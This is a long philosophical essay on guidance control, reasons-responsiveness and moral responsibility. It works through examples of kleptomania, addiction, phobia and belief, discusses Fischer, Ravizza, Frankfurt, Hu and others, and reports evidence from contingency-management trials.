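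Nora knows that stealing is wrong and that prison is likely, so her failure lies in reactivity. Her habit of waiting for the guard to go away complicates this. At ten past three she recognized a sufficient reason not to take the lipstick just then, and she held off. If the action under test is taking the lipstick at ten past three, she did otherwise for a good reason and passes. For her to fail, as intended, we have to describe the action as stealing the lipstick at all, so that waiting is part of doing it. That description is fair, because the complaint against Nora is that she stole, not that she chose the wrong minute. But the result does depend on how we describe the action. And if she would have gone home empty-handed had the guard stayed until closing time, she passes on either description, and the case is different from the one we began with.

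### Making the mechanism one's own

A surgeon could secretly give someone a brain process that recognised and reacted to reasons very well. Fischer doesn't think the victim would have guidance control, because the practical reasoning wouldn't be hers. So he also requires that the mechanism be the agent's own. She makes it her own by taking responsibility for it. *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip* (Ovenden, 2018) describes this as coming to see herself as the agent of the behaviour the mechanism produces.

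In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer (2006) gives three conditions for taking responsibility. An agent must see that her choices and actions have effects in the world. She must accept that the way she acts makes her a fair target for what the philosopher Peter Strawson called the reactive attitudes, such as resentment and gratitude. And these beliefs about herself must be appropriately based on the evidence. People usually acquire them gradually, through moral education.

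A person takes responsibility, in this sense, for a kind of mechanism, so she doesn't have to do it again before each action. Once she has taken responsibility for ordinary deliberation, she also owns the deliberating she does next week. Fischer sums this up by saying that one acquires control by taking control. He has been less attached to the details, and has said that he could drop the condition about reactive attitudes in response to Mele's objection.

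### Ten reasons against a drink

Suppose Maeve is at a bar and about to order another whisky. Imagine ten versions of the evening that differ only in her reason not to buy it, and suppose that each reason is sufficient. In the first, the whisky costs £40. In the others, her rent is due in the morning, she has a job interview at eight, the last bus is about to leave, her stomach is bad, she has promised her sister to stop, she has to drive her son home, she would be paying with a friend's money, the barman will lose his job if he serves her, or she has started taking tablets that would make the drink fatal.

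Maeve makes up her mind in the same ordinary way each time. She recognises every one of the ten reasons except the barman's job, because it has never occurred to her that the licensing rules could be a problem for anyone but the owner. She would act on only one, the tablets, and would order the whisky on the other nine evenings.

Maeve's deliberation isn't strongly responsive, since it fails on nine evenings out of ten, but it is weakly responsive because of the tablets. It is also regularly receptive. The reasons she sees make sense together, three of them are moral (the promise, the drive and the friend's money), and anyone who knew her could understand the gap. Weak reactivity requires only one reaction. Her deliberation is therefore a moderately responsive mechanism, and if she has taken responsibility for it, she has guidance control over buying the whisky, even on the evening when she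 breaks her promise to her sister.

Small changes to the example bring out how much each condition matters.

| Maeve's pattern | Reasons she recognises | Reasons she would act on | Strongly responsive | Weakly responsive | Moderately responsive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As described | 9 | 1 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Even the tablets would not stop her | 9 | 0 | No | No | No |
| She sees only the danger of the tablets | 1 | 1 | No | Yes | No |
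| A price of £60 replaces the barman's job; she sees that £40 is too much but not that £60 is | 9 | 1 | No | Yes | No |
| She sees and acts on every reason | 10 | 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

(In the last row, the ten reasons stand in for all possible ones.) Guidance control disappears completely when the number of reactions drops from one to none, but it doesn't increase when the number rises from one to ten. On the street definition, Maeve has the same control in all five rows, because she gets the whisky if she wants it and goes without if she doesn't.

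### What counts as the same mechanism?

The table assumes that the same mechanism is at work on all ten evenings. But suppose the news about the tablets terrifies Maeve, and her terror makes her refuse the drink when her deliberation couldn't. We might say that she deliberated as usual with something frightening to think about, or that fear replaced deliberation. On the second description, her ordinary deliberation never leads her to refuse the drink, so she moves from the first row to the second, although she behaves in the same way.

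Coates and Swenson give a more realistic example, in which Marcia has promised to collect you from the airport but is depressed, can't get off the couch and never comes. They take the mechanism to be her depressed practical reasoning. They think it plausible that the same mechanism would have got her out of her apartment if she had been offered a million dollars or had smelled smoke, so she meets the minimum for responsibility. If we took the mechanism to be practical reasoning in general, she would meet it more easily, because how she reasons on good days would also count. If we specified the exact depth of her despair that afternoon, she might not meet it. At the extreme, we could include the considerations she weighed, but then we couldn't test the mechanism, because changing her reasons would change the mechanism too.

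Fischer replies that he assumes only that we have intuitions about clear cases of the same and of different mechanisms. He has also argued, when discussing the line between education and indoctrination, that a theory can be helpful even if it leaves a key idea unanalysed, and a defender could extend this to mechanisms. That seems fair when we compare ordinary reasoning with a demon's interference. It helps less with Maeve, Marcia and most real compulsions, where the choice of description determines the answer. The street definition has a similar problem, since somebody has to decide how far the circumstances may vary. But that decision usually affects how much control an agent has, whereas the choice of how to describe a mechanism can change whether the agent counts as having control at all.

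Michael McKenna avoids the problem by applying the test to the agent again. His agent-based account asks what Maeve herself would do, cravings and fears included, so we don't need to decide whether her fear belongs to her deliberation. But with Jerry beside him, Frank as a whole person would go on playing the banjo whatever Hendrix said. An agent-based theorist can reply that Frank keeps his ability to respond to reasons while Jerry stands by, just as a vase packed in foam is still fragile. We can easily tell the vase from the foam, but if a surgeon put a craving into Maeve last week, we have to decide whether it is part of her or part of her surroundings. This is much like the old question about mechanisms.

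R. Jay Wallace also does without mechanisms. He connects responsibility to general powers of reflective self-control, the powers to grasp moral reasons and to govern one's conduct by them. This explains why we don't hold small children responsible. Fischer says in his reply to Pereboom and others that Wallace requires only that the agent have a general capacity when she acts, whereas he himself requires that her choice come from a mechanism "keyed to" the reason she actually faced. The difference matters for Nora, who may be as reasonable as anybody when she is away from the shops. If her general powers are intact, she seems to be responsible for the theft, even though those powers had no chance of stopping her. A defender of Wallace could say that she loses them at the cosmetics counter, but then they are less general than they first appeared.

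### Is reactivity all of a piece?

Fischer and Ravizza hold that one recognised reason isn't enough for regular receptivity, but that a single reaction is enough for reactivity, because reactivity is "all of a piece". If a mechanism can react to one sufficient reason to do otherwise, they think, it can react to any of them. There is some sense in this. Recognising that the barman might lose his job takes different knowledge from recognising that a whisky is overpriced, but both reasons call for the same action, not buying the whisky. If Maeve can put her purse away because of the tablets, she is able to put it away, and her promise to her sister requires nothing more difficult.

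This argument works better for hands than for motives. The prospect of dying tonight may move someone whom a promise could not have moved, however hard she tried. Mele pressed this objection with the example of an agoraphobe who would leave home only for something like a raging fire. *Revising Reasons Reactivity*, a 2014 article, takes up his charge that weak reactivity is inadequate. *Moral Responsibility and Motivational Mechanisms* also argues for much stronger responsiveness than Fischer and Ravizza require. According to Coates and Swenson, McKenna proposes that the agent must react in more than one possible situation, though over a less extensive pattern than receptivity requires.

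In *The Free Will Revolution (Continued)*, Fischer replies that someone who can react to any reason may still find it very difficult to do so on a particular occasion. He is also willing to strengthen the condition by dividing possible situations into "spheres of responsiveness", so that a reaction in a remote enough sphere wouldn't count. And he says that his main conclusions would still hold if he had to give up the claim that reactivity is all of a piece.

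He can also defend the low standard itself. In his view, being responsible makes someone a candidate for praise or blame, but she may not deserve either. How much blame she deserves depends on other things, including how hard it was for her to resist her desires. So Maeve could be responsible for breaking her promise but deserve very little blame, which explains much of the unease about her case. But this defense also makes guidance control rather thin, because the difference between a woman who could easily have refused the drink and one who could barely have refused it no longer counts as a difference in control.

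Coates and Swenson would restore that difference. They think responsibility comes in degrees and depends partly on how similar the actual situation is to the nearest one in which the agent would have acted on a sufficient reason. They compare Marcia with Thomas, who also leaves you at the airport, because he'd rather watch a film he has seen many times. Either of them would have gone out for a million dollars, but a much weaker reason would presumably have been enough for Thomas, so he was more responsible for leaving you there. This makes control more like the street definition, on which it also comes in degrees. Coates and Swenson hold the mechanism fixed and vary the reasons, whereas Shepherd holds the agent's plan fixed and varies the conditions.

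Todd and Tognazzini raise a separate problem about recognition with the case of Tony, who slaps you to amuse his friends. He can recognise anybody else's pain as a reason not to slap them, but inexplicably he can't recognise yours. He recognises plenty of other reasons, and he would have refrained from slapping Jessica because it would hurt her, so his mechanism seems moderately responsive. Yet it hardly seems fair to blame him for ignoring a reason he couldn't recognise. Fischer and Ravizza might reply that such an odd pattern of recognition isn't understandable. But then Tony wouldn't be responsible if he slapped Jessica either, even though he recognises her pain as a reason not to.

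One repair would be to say that receptivity is all of a piece as well, so that anyone who can see some reasons can see them all. That would make local blindness impossible, which is hard to believe. Todd and Tognazzini find a weaker version appealing, on which someone who can see one reason of a given type can see the others of that type. If a friend sees that he shouldn't have broken his promise to Jim but says he can't see what was wrong with breaking one to Jill, he is probably just being obstinate. But the problem returns if we imagine a Tony who is blind to all pain-based reasons.

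The more promising repair requires that the agent can recognise the sufficient reason she actually has. This fits well with Fischer's idea of a mechanism responsive to the actual reason. Maeve could then be responsible on the evening she breaks her promise but not on the evening she causes the barman to lose his job. Some people will still want to blame her for the barman's loss because she ought to have thought about him long before. They are probably blaming her for earlier failures to think, over which she may have had control.

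### The ability to act for good reasons

Susan Wolf identifies free will with the ability to act on good reasons. On what she calls the Reason View, as the encyclopedia describes it, this is the ability to act in accord with "the True and the Good". The standard lies outside the agent's psychology, so someone can't meet it merely by having desires that fit together. Dana Nelkin has defended a related view, on which responsibility depends on the ability to act for good reasons.

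Wolf treats good and bad conduct differently. Suppose a woman sees a child fall into a canal and is so decent that she could not have walked on. Wolf thinks she deserves full credit for jumping in, because she acted as she should for the right reasons, and being able to act irrationally wouldn't have made her any freer. But if someone's makeup leaves her unable to act as reason requires, Wolf thinks it is unreasonable to blame her for failing. So blameworthy conduct requires regulative control, while guidance control is enough for praiseworthy conduct.

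This explains simply why we might excuse Nora, without identifying a mechanism or counting reactions, because she couldn't do the right thing. But Fischer and Ravizza reject the asymmetry. In Whiteley's version of their case, Sam has an implant that would have made him shoot the mayor if he had been about to do anything else, but he shoots the mayor for his own reasons and the implant never operates. Sam couldn't have avoided shooting the mayor, yet he seems fully responsible.

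Unlike Fischer, Wolf also has to defend the power to do otherwise against determinism. She argues that a person's physical states could determine her next physical state without her psychological states determining what she will do, and that only psychological determination would take away the ability blame requires. Fischer can avoid that dispute, but he needs another way to explain why an agent's inability to do right sometimes excuses her and sometimes doesn't. He explains the difference by looking at what actually produced the action.

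### Reasons as actual causes

Carolina Sartorio takes this interest in the actual sequence further. On her account, an agent's freedom depends on the actual causes of what she does, which can include the absence of reasons as well as their presence. Paul took the lipstick partly because no policeman had walked in. The absence of a policeman didn't cause Nora's theft, because her compulsion would have made her steal even if one had been there. Unlike Nora, Paul was therefore sensitive to a range of reasons in what he actually did. An idle demon in the background doesn't change this, because it isn't among the causes.

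Not everyone believes an absence can cause anything. And the natural way to discover whether the lack of a policeman helped to cause Paul's theft is to ask what he would have done if one had come in. Sartorio can reply that this is only how we find out about the causes. We test most causal claims this way, and it doesn't follow that the causes consist in facts about what would have happened.

Heering tries to do without the counterfactuals. He thinks almost everyone understands a response to a reason as an action that tracks the reason across a range of possible situations. But he argues that we really want to know whether it was an accident that the agent did what the reason favoured, and that this depends on how the facts are explained. Two facts are connected non-accidentally if a unified explanation accounts for both and can't be split into a separate explanation for each.

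Omar's cancelled trip illustrates this. At first he stays at home because he has read about a strike, not knowing that his father is in hospital. His father's illness gives him reason to stay, but it is a coincidence that he does, because the illness and his staying have separate explanations. When his cousin rings and he stays for his father's sake, the illness explains why he stays. We can say this without asking what he would have done if the illness had been milder or the cousin had rung an hour later.

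Wrongdoing is harder to explain this way. Paul didn't respond to the reasons against stealing, so they can't explain what he did. He stole because he wanted a lipstick for nothing, and Nora's theft has much the same explanation. If Paul had control and Nora didn't, something else must distinguish them. Heering's chapter on exercising capacities badly suggests that Paul used his capacity to respond to reasons but used it badly, while Nora's capacity played no part in what she did. This answer works only if we can tell a capacity exercised badly from one not exercised at all without relying again on what the person would have done if the reasons had been different.

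## Is getting what one wants enough for control?

Nora's example didn't depend on what else she wanted, but real people who feel compelled to do something often also want to stop. If control means that things turn out as the agent wants, an addict who wants to take a drug and also wants to quit gets one thing he wants and not the other when he takes it. We can't use the street definition to decide whether he is in control until we specify which want counts.

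### Three addicts

In 1971 Harry Frankfurt described three drug addicts who share the same craving. The unwilling addict hates his craving and can say that "a force other than his own" moves him to take the drug (quoted in course notes from Pomona College). The willing addict is pleased with his craving and wants to keep acting on it. The third addict, whom Frankfurt called a wanton, doesn't care which of his desires moves him. According to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a wanton can still have conflicting desires, since he may both want the drug and not want it. He lacks what Frankfurt called a second-order volition, a preference about which desire moves him.

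Suppose each addict goes to a drawer, takes out the drug and injects it. Hu (2020), in *Reasons-Responsiveness, Action and Control*, says that an addict who can't follow his own best judgment lacks self-control, but still has the more basic control needed to move his limbs and open a drawer by sight. That is hard to deny, but it leaves open whether he controls his drug-taking.

If "what one wants" means what one desires most strongly, all three addicts are in control. Each takes the drug because he most wants to, and would not have taken it if he had most wanted not to. This is hard to believe of the unwilling addict, and harder still as his addiction gets worse. Cravings are pro-attitudes, so on Kearns's formula a craving that makes an injection 60 per cent likely gives the addict control over the injection to degree 0.6. If the craving grows until the injection is 99 per cent likely, his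 control rises to 0.99.

People often call a desire the strongest only because the person acted on it. If that is all "strongest" means, nobody could ever lose control of what he does on purpose, and his only failures of control would come from clumsiness, paralysis or bad luck.

The definition works better with intentions than with wants. Suppose the unwilling addict resolves on 100 mornings to get through the day without the drug, and succeeds on 30 of them. On mornings when he makes no such resolution, he always takes it. His resolving raises the chance of a clean day from 0 to 0.30, so he has some control over whether he takes the drug, but not much. This seems about right, and we can reach this conclusion without appealing to reasons.

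But by the evening of a bad day he intends to take the drug, and he carries out that intention perfectly. It isn't obvious why the morning's intention should be the one that counts. The fact that it came first isn't enough. Suppose Leah resolves on Monday never to speak to her brother again, and rings him on Tuesday because she has seen how petty the quarrel was. She has broken her resolution as completely as the addict broke his, but she hasn't lost control of herself. The natural way to explain the difference is that she found a good reason to change her mind.

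A defender of the street definition can try to explain the difference between Leah and the addict without appealing to reasons, by asking which desire each wants to act on. On Tuesday Leah no longer wants to be someone who keeps her resolution, while the addict still wants to keep his even as he opens the drawer. On this proposal, only the desire the agent endorses counts, and the unwilling addict lacks control because that desire goes unsatisfied.

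The willing addict gets what he wants, but he lacks control under the strongest form of the street definition, which also requires that the outcome would have followed his wants if they had been different. If he had stopped endorsing the craving, it would still have moved him to take the drug. Sripada (2017) likewise holds, in *Frankfurt's Unwilling and Willing Addicts*, that both addicts lack control over their actions and differ only in whether those actions express their selves. Frankfurt excused the unwilling addict but thought that the willing one could be responsible for taking the drug. If Frankfurt was right about that and Sripada is right about control, then responsibility sometimes depends on self-expression and not on control.

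The willing addict may still have some control, though. According to *Frankfurt's Theory*, a set of course notes from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, he would do whatever was necessary to get his desire for the drug back if a desire to abstain ever took over. This makes him a little like the driver coasting downhill, who leaves the car alone because he likes where it is going. But the driver could also brake. The willing addict can make sure that he keeps taking the drug but not that he stops, so at best he has part of the driver's control.

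### Which want is the agent's own?

If only endorsed wants count, wantons would have no control over anything they do, because they endorse nothing. Frankfurt thought that all non-human animals and children were wantons, so a leopard would have no control either, though the street definition was supposed to cover leopards easily. A defender could let plain desires count for agents who endorse nothing. The wanton addict would then control his drug-taking and the unwilling addict wouldn't, although the same craving leads both to take the drug.

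This is less strange than it sounds if control is always relative to some want. The unwilling addict controls his drug-taking relative to his craving, but not relative to his wish to stop. The wanton has no such wish, so he has one fewer way to lack control. This version of the street definition describes both men accurately without mentioning reasons. But it doesn't settle whether the unwilling addict *himself* is in control, which is what his wife wants to know. We can answer her only if one of his wants counts as what he himself wants.

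A higher-order want doesn't gain authority merely by being about another want. Watson raised this objection to Frankfurt in "Free Agency" and proposed that we look instead at what the agent values. Valuing something is hard to separate from thinking there are reasons for it.

Hu sets out Christopher Franklin's more general argument against letting any one kind of mental state stand in for the agent. If the state is an ordinary one, such as a desire, the agent can be alienated from it, as the unwilling addict is from his craving. If it is a special one, such as a preference that has survived critical reflection, it won't be involved every time she acts for herself. People sometimes act against their considered preferences out of perversity or for adventure, and these are still things they do.

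Hu answers that a desire partly represents the agent if it fits coherently with her other mental states and would give way to opposing reasons. In Hu's example, Richard fetches a beer because he is thirsty, but he would have left it in the fridge if he had remembered his doctor's advice or an essay he had to write. His desire for the beer is his own even though he has never stopped to endorse it. The unwilling addict's craving conflicts with the rest of his mind and wouldn't give way to anything, so it doesn't represent him.

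If this is the right test, reasons enter the street definition through the word "wants". A defender could try to keep the requirement of coherence and drop the appeal to reasons. The addict's craving threatens his job, savings and marriage, all of which he wants to keep, so we can identify it as the want that doesn't fit without asking what there is reason to do. This works less well for someone whose wants cohere around a mistake. Hu borrows the example of Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery against his own best judgment. Everything Huck has learned to approve of favors turning Jim in, so by the standards of coherence and endorsement, his decency is foreign to him. Yet most readers think that it belongs to him and are glad that he acted on it, perhaps because it responds to a reason that his other attitudes keep him from seeing.

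The street definition can stay free of reasons only if we judge control separately for each want, or use a test of fit that would count Huck's best impulse against him. Judging each want separately seems better. It is enough for assessing how well someone steers, aims or steals, and is incomplete only for assessing whether the person was in control of himself.

### The man who would leave only for a fire

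Getting what one wants may not be enough for control even when there is no inner struggle. The philosopher Keith Lehrer imagined being offered a bowl of small red sugar balls and having a pathological aversion to them, perhaps because they look like drops of blood. He would take one if he chose to, since nothing is wrong with his hand, but he can't bring himself to make that choice.

Hu uses this example against an older tradition, from Hume to A. J. Ayer, which holds that a person could have done otherwise if he would have done otherwise had he chosen to. The street definition has the same problem when "wants" means "chooses" or "most wants". What happens to the sweets always matches what Lehrer chooses, but no sweet he could be offered would get him to choose a red one. Hu recommends asking instead whether the agent would respond to reasons. If Lehrer wouldn't take a red sweet for any reason,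 he isn't free to take one, even if his hand always moves as he chooses.

Alfred Mele's example of an agoraphobe shows that this remedy depends on how responsive to reasons we require someone to be. Fred's agoraphobia is so powerful that he hasn't left his house in ten years, though he would leave if it were on fire. Suppose his daughter is getting married across the road and he stays indoors, although he knows that her wedding is a sufficient reason to go.

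Fred has almost no control over whether he leaves the house relative to his wish to see the wedding, but he has plenty relative to his strongest desire, which is to stay inside. He does stay, and he would walk out if he most wanted to go. Surprisingly, Fischer and Ravizza have to side with the second verdict. Fred recognises reasons in an orderly way, including some moral ones, and there is one reason for which he would go out, which is all that weak reactivity requires. If his agoraphobia operates through a mechanism that he has made his own, he has guidance control over staying at home.

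Mele compares Fred with Phil, who meets all the intuitive standards for being a responsible agent but has become convinced that he isn't a fair target for resentment or gratitude. Fischer and Ravizza's theory implies that Fred is responsible and Phil isn't, but Mele thinks the reverse is true.

Fischer replies that Fred's compulsion is strong but not irresistible, and again separates responsibility from blameworthiness. He also argues that a theory should capture the clear cases by natural principles but may give jarring results in a few others, because responsibility is itself "messy around the edges". But Fred is not an oddity, which weakens this reply. Severe phobias, compulsions and addictions are where people most want a theory of control to help, and in many of these cases some extreme threat, such as a fire, would get the sufferer moving.

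Fischer's spheres of responsiveness could exclude Fred, if a fire is remote enough. But Fischer admits that it may be hard to say how strong an urge must be to remove responsibility, and adds that he doesn't need to say. That leaves the standard unset, and if we set it by first deciding which sufferers seem blameless, responsiveness doesn't explain why they are blameless.

McKenna's demand for more than one reaction is more definite. It excludes a Fred who would leave for a fire and nothing else. But a man who would leave for a fire would probably also leave for a flood, a gas leak or a collapsing roof. He then reacts in many situations, and in a pattern anyone can understand, since he leaves to save his life. McKenna needs to add that the reasons must differ in kind, or that some must be about as strong as the reasons people ordinarily face. Whiteley's early suggestion to restrict which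 reasons count would have a similar effect.

We should probably treat control as a matter of degree instead of drawing a single line. Fred has a little control over leaving his house, and someone who would go out for the wedding but not for a pint of milk has more. Coates and Swenson's measure, on which the distance to the nearest effective reason affects how responsible the agent is, gives this result. So does the street definition, if we count how often Fred gets out of the door when he has resolved to. The two measures should usually give the same result for Fred, because the same phobia stops him from acting on his reasons and from carrying out his resolutions.

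### Do addicts respond to incentives?

Frankfurt's addicts and Nora can't stop, by stipulation. Whether many real addicts resemble them is an empirical question, although people have often tried to settle it by argument. Heyman (2017) describes the reasoning. Socrates held that nobody willingly goes towards what is worse for him. If he was right, and drugs do addicts more harm than good, then something must compel addicts who relapse. Heyman notes that English clergymen said much the same about four centuries ago, when they called drunkenness a disease that robbed its victims of "all rules of reason".

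The same argument would show that many ordinary people act under compulsion. Paul, the ordinary thief, did something he could see was a bad idea, and so does everyone who stays up too late before an early flight. Unless all of them are under compulsion, relapse alone doesn't show that an addict is under compulsion.

A more direct test is to give addicts a reason to abstain and see what they do. In New York, the psychologist Carl Hart and colleagues recruited small groups of regular crack smokers who weren't looking for treatment, and had them live on a hospital research ward. The participants sampled a dose of cocaine, then had several chances to choose between another dose of the same size and either $5 in cash or a $5 shop voucher. They mostly chose the drug when the dose was large, but often took the alternative when it was small. In the results Hart's group published in 2000, participants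 chose cocaine less often when the alternative was cash than when it was a voucher. In later experiments, Hart offered methamphetamine users either $5 or $20 as the alternative, and they chose the drug less often when offered $20.

These participants were only passing up one dose, away from their everyday lives, and they could buy more drugs when they left. Contingency management, a treatment that pays patients for staying off a drug, requires more of them. Stephen Higgins and colleagues (1994) randomly assigned 40 cocaine-dependent patients to a 24-week behavioural treatment with or without vouchers for cocaine-free urine samples. The vouchers gained value with each consecutive clean sample and returned to their starting value after a failure. In the voucher group, 75 per cent of patients completed the treatment, against 40 per cent in the other group. The longest period of continuous abstinence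 averaged 11.7 weeks with vouchers and 6.0 weeks without.

Later reviews support the main finding but suggest that the effect shrinks after the incentives stop. A 2021 meta-analysis by Bolívar and colleagues found that incentives had medium to large effects on stimulant use among patients also taking medication for opioid addiction. Ginley and colleagues (2021) pooled 23 trials and found that, up to a year after treatment, the odds of abstinence were about 1.2 times as high for patients who had received incentives as for those who hadn't.

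These results are strong evidence against the view that addicts in general are like Nora. Many addicts change what they do when the reasons change, even when the new reason is a sum of money far less compelling than a burning house. In Fischer and Ravizza's terms, their mechanisms are at least weakly reactive, and often more reactive than that standard requires.

The results don't show how general this reactivity is. Some patients with vouchers still dropped out or used cocaine, and an average improvement doesn't show whether those patients could have done better. The patients who did respond presumably had much weightier reasons to abstain already, such as their health, their children or their freedom, yet a modest voucher helped where these hadn't been enough. If someone who can react to one reason to do otherwise can react to any, as Fischer and Ravizza think, a patient's response to the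 voucher shows that he could have stopped for his children. But the voucher is certain, it comes soon, and it depends on this week's test alone, whereas no single dose will make him lose his children. He may be able to respond to a small reward with these features and still have great trouble responding to a weightier reason that lacks them. It is therefore risky to infer from his response to the voucher that he could have acted on his other reasons just as easily.

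The participants also may not have been responding to reasons in the relevant sense. Money creates a competing want, and a defender of the street definition can say that they simply acted on the stronger want. Lenoir and colleagues (2007) let rats choose between intravenous cocaine and water sweetened with saccharin, and most preferred the water, but we don't conclude that the rats recognised a sufficient reason to abstain. With human beings we have evidence beyond the choices themselves, because people can tell us what they were considering, plan how to spend the money and connect it with the rest of their lives.

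Agule (2017), in *Responsibility, Reasons-responsiveness, and History*, rejects the kind of reasoning that holds an addict responsible anyway because he chose to start. Agule considers a man who shoots and kills a close friend while delirious after days of drinking and taking barbiturates. The man's history may explain why he couldn't respond to reasons when he fired, but on Agule's view he is responsible for the killing only if he had that ability at the time. We therefore have to judge an addict's first dose, his missed appointment and tonight's injection separately, as he may have had a good deal of control over some of them and little over others.

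### Animals, children and psychopaths

A two-year-old carries a cup of milk across the kitchen, watching the rim and slowing down when the milk tilts. She gets it to the table because she wants to. On the street definition, she has a fair amount of control over the cup, and anyone watching would agree. A cat stalking a bird has more control over its movements than she has over hers.

Neither responds to many reasons. The child might put the cup down for a biscuit, but not because her brother is crying or because the carpet is new. Agule says we don't hold children responsible because their abilities to perceive moral reasons and act on them are still developing. That is a good explanation of why we don't blame her for the carpet, but a poor one of how she got the milk to the table. Still, like the leopard, she is not a counterexample to reason-responsive accounts, because they don't have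 to cover every kind of control.

Children are a problem for any account with a sharp threshold, because they become responsible agents gradually. Over many years, a child comes to recognise more reasons and to act on more of those she recognises. Under weak reactivity, a child who could recognise a wide and sensible range of reasons, some of them moral, would satisfy the responsiveness condition as soon as she could act on one of them. This is much too early, for the same reason that weak reactivity was too lenient in Fred's case.

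Self-restraint doesn't require any grasp of the reasons for it. A trained dog will sit with a biscuit on its nose until its owner gives the word. It wants the biscuit but holds still, which looks like fairly impressive control. Hu makes a similar point with a soldier lying in ambush, who longs to brush a fly off his face and exercises control by doing nothing. The soldier knows why he mustn't move, while the dog has learned only that waiting works. On the street definition the two are alike, since in both cases one want governs the body against the pull of another. But if the reason for keeping still goes away, the soldier can work that out for himself, perhaps from a distant radio, whereas the dog will still wait for the word.

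The psychopath, as philosophers usually describe him, is almost the reverse of the small child. He plans well, waits for his moment, and gives up a scheme when the risk gets too high, but he doesn't respond to the fact that someone else will suffer. He controls what he does as fully as anyone on the street definition. Fischer and Ravizza's account implies that he lacks guidance control if he can't recognise any moral reasons, and so isn't morally responsible, though we may still have good reason to lock him up.

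It is less clear whether real psychopaths fit this description. Hu suggests that we are reluctant to hold them responsible partly because we don't know whether they fail to understand the value of moral reasons or are merely indifferent to it. On Fischer and Ravizza's account, their responsibility depends on which is true. A man who can't see that his victim's pain counts against hurting her has a failure of receptivity, so he isn't responsible. A man who sees this but doesn't care can still have guidance control, like the thief who would stop only for the police, and so be responsible. It would be very hard to tell the two men apart in an interview, because both could say "it hurts her" when asked what was wrong with what they did.

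One might also doubt that the uncomprehending psychopath lacks control. A colour-blind driver who can't tell red from green can still steer. She lacks information, and once she learns that the top light means stop, she drives as well as anyone. Similarly, the psychopath would behave well if every act of cruelty carried a large enough fine. On this view, the requirement that an agent recognise moral reasons is a condition on understanding, and Fischer and Ravizza are wrong to make it part of control.

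They could answer that a fact can correct the driver's defect, whereas the psychopath already knows that his victim is in pain. He can't give that fact any weight, and without a fine he can't use it to guide what he does. This answer is reasonable if control over conduct includes control over which considerations guide it. A defender of the street definition denies that, so the example won't persuade anyone who wasn't already inclined to agree. The example does show that the two sides can agree completely on how the psychopath behaves and still disagree about whether he lacks control.

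### One scale or two?

Hu proposes that human agency is a continuum from basic voluntary control to actions that merit moral evaluation. On this view, a child carrying milk, an addict opening a drawer and a thief weighing the risks would have different degrees of the same kind of agency.

In Hu's account, a controller must have a goal and be causally connected to the thing it controls, or at least disposed to affect it. How much control it has depends on accuracy (how closely the result matches the goal), reliability (how accurate it is on average in similar situations) and flexibility (how it adjusts its goals to its circumstances and its actions to its goals). A thermostat set to 15 degrees has a little of both kinds of flexibility, since it switches from warming the room to cooling it when the room gets too hot, and runs the right machinery in each case.

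Responding to reasons can naturally be treated as a kind of flexibility. Someone who drops a plan because it would hurt a friend has adjusted her goal to her circumstances, which could be seen as a much richer version of what the thermostat does. This would explain why the cases in between are so hard to classify. It also fits Hu's view that no sharp line separates control from its absence, and that what counts as enough depends on the context. When a doctor asks a patient to raise his arm after an operation, a weak, wobbly movement is still an action, though it would be far too poorly controlled for a tennis serve.

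But the thermostat changes only its intermediate goals. It switches from heating to cooling to keep the room at 15 degrees, and no circumstance will lead it to change that target. Nora likewise adapts her methods but never her aim. If flexibility includes adjusting intermediate goals, she can score very highly without being any more responsive to the reasons against stealing. A defender of the continuum could say that most aims are themselves means to something further, so the difference between revising a method and revising an aim is also gradual. This is true of most people's aims, but Nora's aim is not a means to anything further.

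Putting basic control at the bottom of a single scale and responsiveness to reasons at the top also implies that more responsiveness brings more basic control. The patient raising his arm is a counterexample. He is barely in control of his arm, but he is fully responsive to reasons, since he raises it for a good reason and would lower it at once if the doctor told him that he was tearing his stitches. Nora has superb control of her hands but doesn't respond to reasons about whether to steal, so neither of them is simply further along the scale than the other. This needn't refute Hu's account, because Hu accepts that control has several aspects and that different combinations of them can lead to different judgements, but it does count against picturing control as a line. Basic control and responsiveness to reasons may well consist of the same kinds of causes, as Hu argues, and still need to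 be measured separately, as height and weight do.

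## Control over beliefs and other attitudes

Nora gets what she wants, and no reason against stealing can stop her. With beliefs, people are usually in the opposite position. Suppose Priya is sitting at a window on a dry morning when a rich eccentric with a reliable mind-reading machine offers her £10,000 if she believes at noon that it is raining. She wants to believe it and tries hard, but at noon she still believes that it is dry. At five past twelve she sees drops on the glass and believes that it is raining, although the belief can no longer earn her the money.

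On the street definition, Priya has no control over this belief, because she would have believed the same thing no matter what she wanted to believe. If we extend reason-responsive accounts from conduct to belief, she has plenty of control over it, because the belief changed as soon as the evidence did.

In *Control, Attitudes, and Accountability*, Portmore gives three features of volitional control, the kind we have over our intentional actions. Someone with this control can do something just by trying, can do it for any reason she thinks sufficient, and can usually choose when. Priya could touch her nose for £10,000, either now or after lunch. Her belief about the rain has none of these features. McHugh points out in *Attitudinal Control* that nobody can put off believing something for five minutes or believe it only on Tuesdays.

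Priya could still have brought about some beliefs indirectly. If the prize had been for believing that the window was open, she could have opened the window. For the belief about the rain, she could have tried a hypnotist. Either way, she would have acted on something to produce the belief. The street definition counts this as control over the belief, which seems right, though for most beliefs the method is slow and unreliable.

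Resentment is similar. People often advise a friend to let go of a grudge because she is only hurting herself. In *Reflection and Responsibility*, Hieronymi (2014) compares this to advising someone to believe that everything will be fine because she will feel better in the meantime. The friend may agree that she would be better off without the grudge and still be unable to let it go, whereas a sincere apology might end it at once. Fear fits this pattern less well. My fear of a snake ought to disappear when I see that it is rubber, but it may not.

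### Settling a question

Hieronymi starts from how we control ordinary objects. We think about how a thing should be, then act on it to make it that way. This involves both awareness of the thing and discretion, meaning we can change it for any reason we think good enough. This model is very close to the street definition.

It is natural to apply the same model to our own minds. On this view, people are responsible for what they do, and cats aren't, because people can inspect their own minds and change them. Hieronymi objects that inspecting something doesn't give anyone control over it, so any control must come from changing it. But changing one's own mind on purpose is itself an intentional action, so the ability to do it doesn't explain why people are responsible for their intentional actions.

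Hieronymi's own explanation begins with an observation from Anscombe. When someone acts intentionally, we can ask her why, meaning to ask for her reasons. The question still applies if she had no particular reason, just as the question of how much money is in your pocket still applies when the answer is none. According to Hieronymi, it applies because the agent has settled for herself the question of whether to do the thing. Her answer to that second question reveals something of what she finds true or worth doing, and that is what other people resent or admire in her.

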